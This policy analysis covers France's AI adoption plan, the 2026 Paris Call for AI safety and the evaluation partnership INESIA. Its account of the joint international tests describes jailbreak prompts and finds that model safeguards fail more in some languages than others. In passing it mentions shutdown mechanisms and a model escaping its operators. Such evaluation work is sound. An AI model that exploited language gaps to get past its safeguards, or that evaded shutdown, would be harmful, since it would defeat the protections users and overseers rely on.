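On 1 July 2025 Chappaz launched "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to spread the technology through French business. It is the clearest case of her views becoming policy, and Bayrou's preface names her as the minister in charge of it. The targets for 2030, in the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), are steep:

| Companies | Using AI in 2025 | Target for 2030 |
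|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 53% | 100% |
| Small and medium-sized, including mid-caps | 13% | 80% |
| Very small | 8% | 50% |

The government set aside €200 million to support companies. It would pay 40% of the cost of a ten-day visit from an expert who looks for useful applications, guarantee bank loans for larger projects, and give 100 promising companies eighteen months of help. It also planned a network of 300 "AI ambassadors" and an online academy, and wanted 15 million people trained by 2030. Regular meetings between suppliers and customers were meant to steer companies towards French and European products, which reflects Chappaz's concern about dependence.

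In her preface to the plan, Chappaz wrote that AI "is not a risk if we master it" and was an opportunity for those who adopted it. Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, the labour minister, went further, saying that the real risk for jobs and competitiveness was missing out on AI. The plan has chapters on awareness, training and finance, but none on checking whether a tool is reliable or on complying with the AI Act. Training can prevent some careless use, but it is less help to a small company trying to judge a product whose workings it cannot inspect.

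### Has the French position moved?

France's approach to the most advanced AI models changed in late 2026, though not steadily. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of these models on 21 September, but France did not sign. On 9 November, after talks with about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers, Macron published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

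Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, which are directly relevant to loss of control, a subject the leaders left out of their 2025 Paris statement. The signatories also agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Macron's three priorities were independent public assessments, faster alerts and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, 2026, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*).

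CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the Call was too weak. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadlines and no common limit on the risks a company may take, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to avoid a test. The signatories also still present safety largely as a means to adoption. The version published by the Dutch government, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives their ambition as laying the foundations for "safe adoption", which is close to what Chappaz had been saying about trust since 2025. She was advising Macron on AI by November, but her job title alone does not show that she was involved in the Call.

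## What is INESIA, and what has it done?

INESIA is a partnership of four public bodies that test, study or secure AI systems, and two government services steer it. It is not a legal entity, so most of its early work appeared under the name of a member or of the international network it belongs to. This makes INESIA's own contribution hard to measure.

### From a think-tank proposal to a launch

A year before the launch, Milo Rignell argued for a French testing body in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024), a policy paper for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced safety institutes in late 2023, and Rignell wrote that France was behind, although it was about to host a summit on the subject. He proposed that the government bring existing organisations together in an evaluation centre in 2024. Parliament would later pass a law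 creating a full authority to test the most advanced systems and help companies manage risks and comply with the AI Act.

Rignell thought testing was useful with or without regulation. Testing provides a minimum safety net in a country without strict rules, because a government that discovers an unacceptable risk can still step in. Where rules exist, the results help lawmakers keep up with the technology.

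INESIA resembles the first stage of this plan, though it came about a year late and without the second stage. Ministers did not necessarily take the idea from Rignell. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, said in the institute's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that Inria had already been working on evaluation with INESIA's other three members for more than a year.

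France also had international commitments. In November 2024, before it had an institute of its own, it became a founding member of the network of institutes agreed in Seoul. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) presents the launch as a follow-up to Seoul. It quotes the economy ministry's explanation that sensitive sectors such as medicine and education needed tools to guarantee the security of AI, and that support for innovation had to "go hand in hand" with anticipating risks.

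Chappaz announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened. She said it would help people "use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy, which drew on material from the French foreign ministry.

### Was it a first in Europe?

A week later, Prime Minister Bayrou called the institute "a first in Europe" in his preface to *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle. The body of the paper also describes INESIA as "the first European institute" for AI evaluation and security.

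As written, the claim is wrong. Britain had founded its institute fourteen months earlier, and the same page of the paper lists the United Kingdom as a member of the network France was joining. If Bayrou meant the European Union, he was closer to the truth. The European Commission's AI Office already belonged to the network, but it is an EU body rather than a national one, and Spain's AI agency, which opened in 2024, is a supervisor that enforces rules. France could fairly have claimed to have the first national institute of this type in an EU member state.

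### Two supervisors and four members

The SGDSN coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. The DGE is the economy ministry's department for business, and much of its work is helping companies grow. The government gave them joint charge of INESIA, which put people who worry about attacks on France beside people who want French firms to adopt AI quickly. Each already had ties to one of the members, since ANSSI is part of the SGDSN and PEReN depends on the DGE for its administration. Inria and LNE are public establishments with their own management.

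ANSSI contributes its knowledge of how attackers break into systems and how to stop them. LNE, the national metrology laboratory, has the longest record of testing. LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations over 15 years, covering robots and systems that process language and images. PEReN supplies data scientists to the authorities that regulate online platforms. It has worked with Inria on RegalIA, a project that examines from the outside how the algorithms of companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Inria also contributes research into new ways of testing, for which it can draw on university laboratories across the country.

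The interministerial committee gave INESIA three fields of work: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the application of AI regulation, and evaluating models' performance and reliability. Members describe the national-security field differently. LNE calls it "securing advanced models", while Le Voyer did not list it among the missions and instead listed building an Inria-led research programme. The difference matters because this field is closest to the British institute's work.

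Le Voyer considered the link with regulation the "major difference" between INESIA and its foreign counterparts. He wanted INESIA to provide measurements and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. This work is useful because a regulator cannot enforce a duty to be "robust" until somebody has decided how to measure robustness. But it is a lot of work for a small partnership, and little of it concerns the most capable models. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties gave the members more time but made the work less urgent.

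### What "sécurité" means

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. French also has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but their meanings vary by field. In nuclear engineering, *sûreté* means preventing accidents. In aviation, *sûreté* means protecting against hijackers and bombs, while *sécurité* means preventing crashes.

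French writers on AI have not settled on a term either. Rignell translated "AI safety institutes" as *instituts de sûreté de l'IA*. The government chose *sécurité* for INESIA's name, but used *sûreté de fonctionnement*, an engineering term for dependability, to describe part of its third field. The official English translations also differ. LNE's English page uses "Evaluation and Security", while Campus France uses "evaluation and safety".

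Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, to signal a focus on crime and national security. Because its name is ambiguous, INESIA could emphasize either safety or security without a similar change. The name also leaves open whether the institute deals with loss of control. The phrase "systemic risks in the field of national security" could cover a model that escapes its operators, but the concrete examples in the founding descriptions are mostly cyber risks and test scores.

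### No budget of its own

According to Le Voyer, INESIA has no legal personality and the government created no new entity. INESIA therefore can't hire people, hold a budget or sign a contract in its own name. Its staff remain employees of the four members. LNE reports that the institute has support from France 2030 but gives no amount.

It also has no power of its own to make a company hand over a model. PEReN is legally allowed to collect publicly accessible data from online platforms for its research, but that is of little use for testing an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. That kind of testing requires a member or the state to reach an agreement with the developer, and none of the launch documents mentions one.

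According to the Assemblée nationale's record of Chappaz's hearing on 18 March 2025, Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, asked what resources INESIA would have. She also asked whether France was settling for "a small observatory" that could not stand up to the information warfare of the great powers.

Chappaz said the government had taken a pragmatic approach to INESIA by pooling the strengths of existing institutes "rather than creating an additional structure", which would have added costs. She said the members could assess models' security, transparency and compliance with the AI Act, including for the core functions of the state, and help those who evaluate products on the market. She cited the international network as the wider setting for this work.

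Chappaz gave no budget or staff numbers, which left D'Intorni's first question unanswered. D'Intorni's second question was partly misdirected, because countering information warfare is Viginum's job rather than INESIA's. Still, Chappaz's argument for pooling has some merit. LNE's engineers had years of experience, and a new institute would have had to hire them away or build up that experience itself. Setting up a separate agency could also have taken until long after the summit.

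The drawback is that each member has other work and answers to its own management. By the summer of 2026, ANSSI was receiving so many requests to assess products and systems containing AI that it sought a second opinion on how it planned to carry out future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Its call for tenders was aimed at a working group called Sepia. An agency with that much demand for its experts has fewer of them to lend to a partnership.

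The British institute, by contrast, reported in 2025 that it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it could use large public computing facilities. Under agreements with developers, it had already tested models before their public release, including OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic in 2024, both jointly with its American counterpart. The two countries' spending can't be compared precisely, because the French members pay for AI testing out of their general budgets. But Britain has a dedicated team for testing advanced models, and Chappaz's explanation shows that France chose not to fund one.

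### The first publications

On 7 February 2025, within a week of INESIA's launch, its member ANSSI presented a paper on cyber risks, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, at the scientific days before the summit. Fellow members Inria, LNE and PEReN signed it, as did the foreign partners, the data protection authority CNIL and the armed forces ministry's AI agency. Le Voyer counted the paper as a contribution Inria had made through INESIA, although the drafting must have begun well before the institute existed.

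For the summit, Inria also worked with LNE, the computing agency GENCI and the company Hugging Face to prepare a leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their test scores. Most such tests are in English, but this leaderboard included new ones in French, with questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam. A ranking like this can help a ministry or a company choose a model for work in French, but it has little bearing on how dangerous a model is, since a model that passes the exam can still help someone commit fraud.

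### A joint test in ten languages

The French members' clearest early role in safety testing came through the international network. Its second joint exercise, in February 2025, examined whether the safeguards that companies build into their models also work in languages other than English. Companies do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in that language may comply in another. Indiplomacy reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom played leading roles in the exercise, and that France supplied datasets for its cybersecurity evaluations.

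For the multilingual part, the testers gave two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: English, French, Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Another language model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and human annotators also checked the replies.

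The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences between languages depended on the type of harm. The automatic judge was less reliable in some cases than in others, so a laboratory that used it alone could have reported the wrong level of safety. The testers also found that prompts about local crimes or customs could lose their point when translated literally, and that the annotators had needed clearer instructions.

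These findings are as much about how to test as about the two models. They are valuable to a country that wants safe AI in French, and no single institute could easily have covered ten languages. However, neither model was among the most capable of the time, and the exercise did not require a developer's cooperation because anyone can download Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

France also took part in the third exercise, published in July 2025, which tested AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or email. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. This time the participants tested closed models as well as open ones. They focused on methodological problems because agent testing was so new, and they warned against reading much into the scores.

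The network changed its name in December 2025, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits INESIA, which had "evaluation" in its own name from the start and was always meant to measure ordinary performance too. The change also dropped "safety", the word that had tied the network to the Bletchley summit, although the joint tests had already covered crime, fraud and cyberattacks under the old name.

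### New money and a new task in 2026

On 22 September 2026 Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French science-monitoring service, describes it as part of France 2030 and of Inria's role as the "programme agency" for digital research. In that role, Inria organises national research beyond its own laboratories. The announcement's subtitle calls the programme a "scientific roadmap".

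LaLIST does not mention INESIA, but the 2026 programme is fairly clearly linked to it. In early 2025 Le Voyer said the institute's missions included a research programme on evaluation, which Inria would lead as programme agency. The 2026 programme has the same subject, leader and framework. It is best understood as the research part of INESIA's plan, funded through Inria because INESIA cannot receive money.

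The sum is close to the €15 million over five years the expert commission had recommended in 2024 for an evaluation ecosystem, but less than a fifth of what the British institute reported for a single year. Research money pays for better methods, which the joint exercises had shown to be badly needed, but not for a permanent team that can examine a new model in the days before its release.

The government's 2026 strategy against information manipulation gave evaluators another task. Its part on regulating platforms and generative AI services includes the objective of strengthening the national capacity to assess the risks that AI poses in this field. This objective fits INESIA's national-security mission and is a belated reply to D'Intorni. Evaluators could, for instance, measure how readily a model writes propaganda in the voices of many invented people, while Viginum looks for such campaigns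 online.

### Can France test the strongest models?

French evaluators, like any customer, can study any model that its developer sells to the public. Models that a company has not yet released or offers only to chosen partners are harder to study, and early warnings are most useful for these models.

European bodies were slow to get access to these models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, in June 2026. Only in September did Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, report for the French news site Brief IA that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Levy presented the tests as the first checks under the enforceable AI Act. That description may be misleading, because the AI Office, not ENISA, is responsible for enforcing the Act's rules for these models.

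The Act could give French specialists access to general-purpose models. The Commission can require a developer to provide access for evaluation, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work, who could come from Inria or LNE. They would be working for the Commission, however, and France could not order such a test by itself.

INESIA's other route is voluntary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise of outside testing but does not give INESIA the right to choose which model is tested or when.

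On 7 December 2026, four weeks after the Call, INESIA published a first batch of work. This was twenty-two months after Chappaz's announcement and fourteen months after she left the government. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described the publication as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety, though the country is far behind the United States and China in building models.
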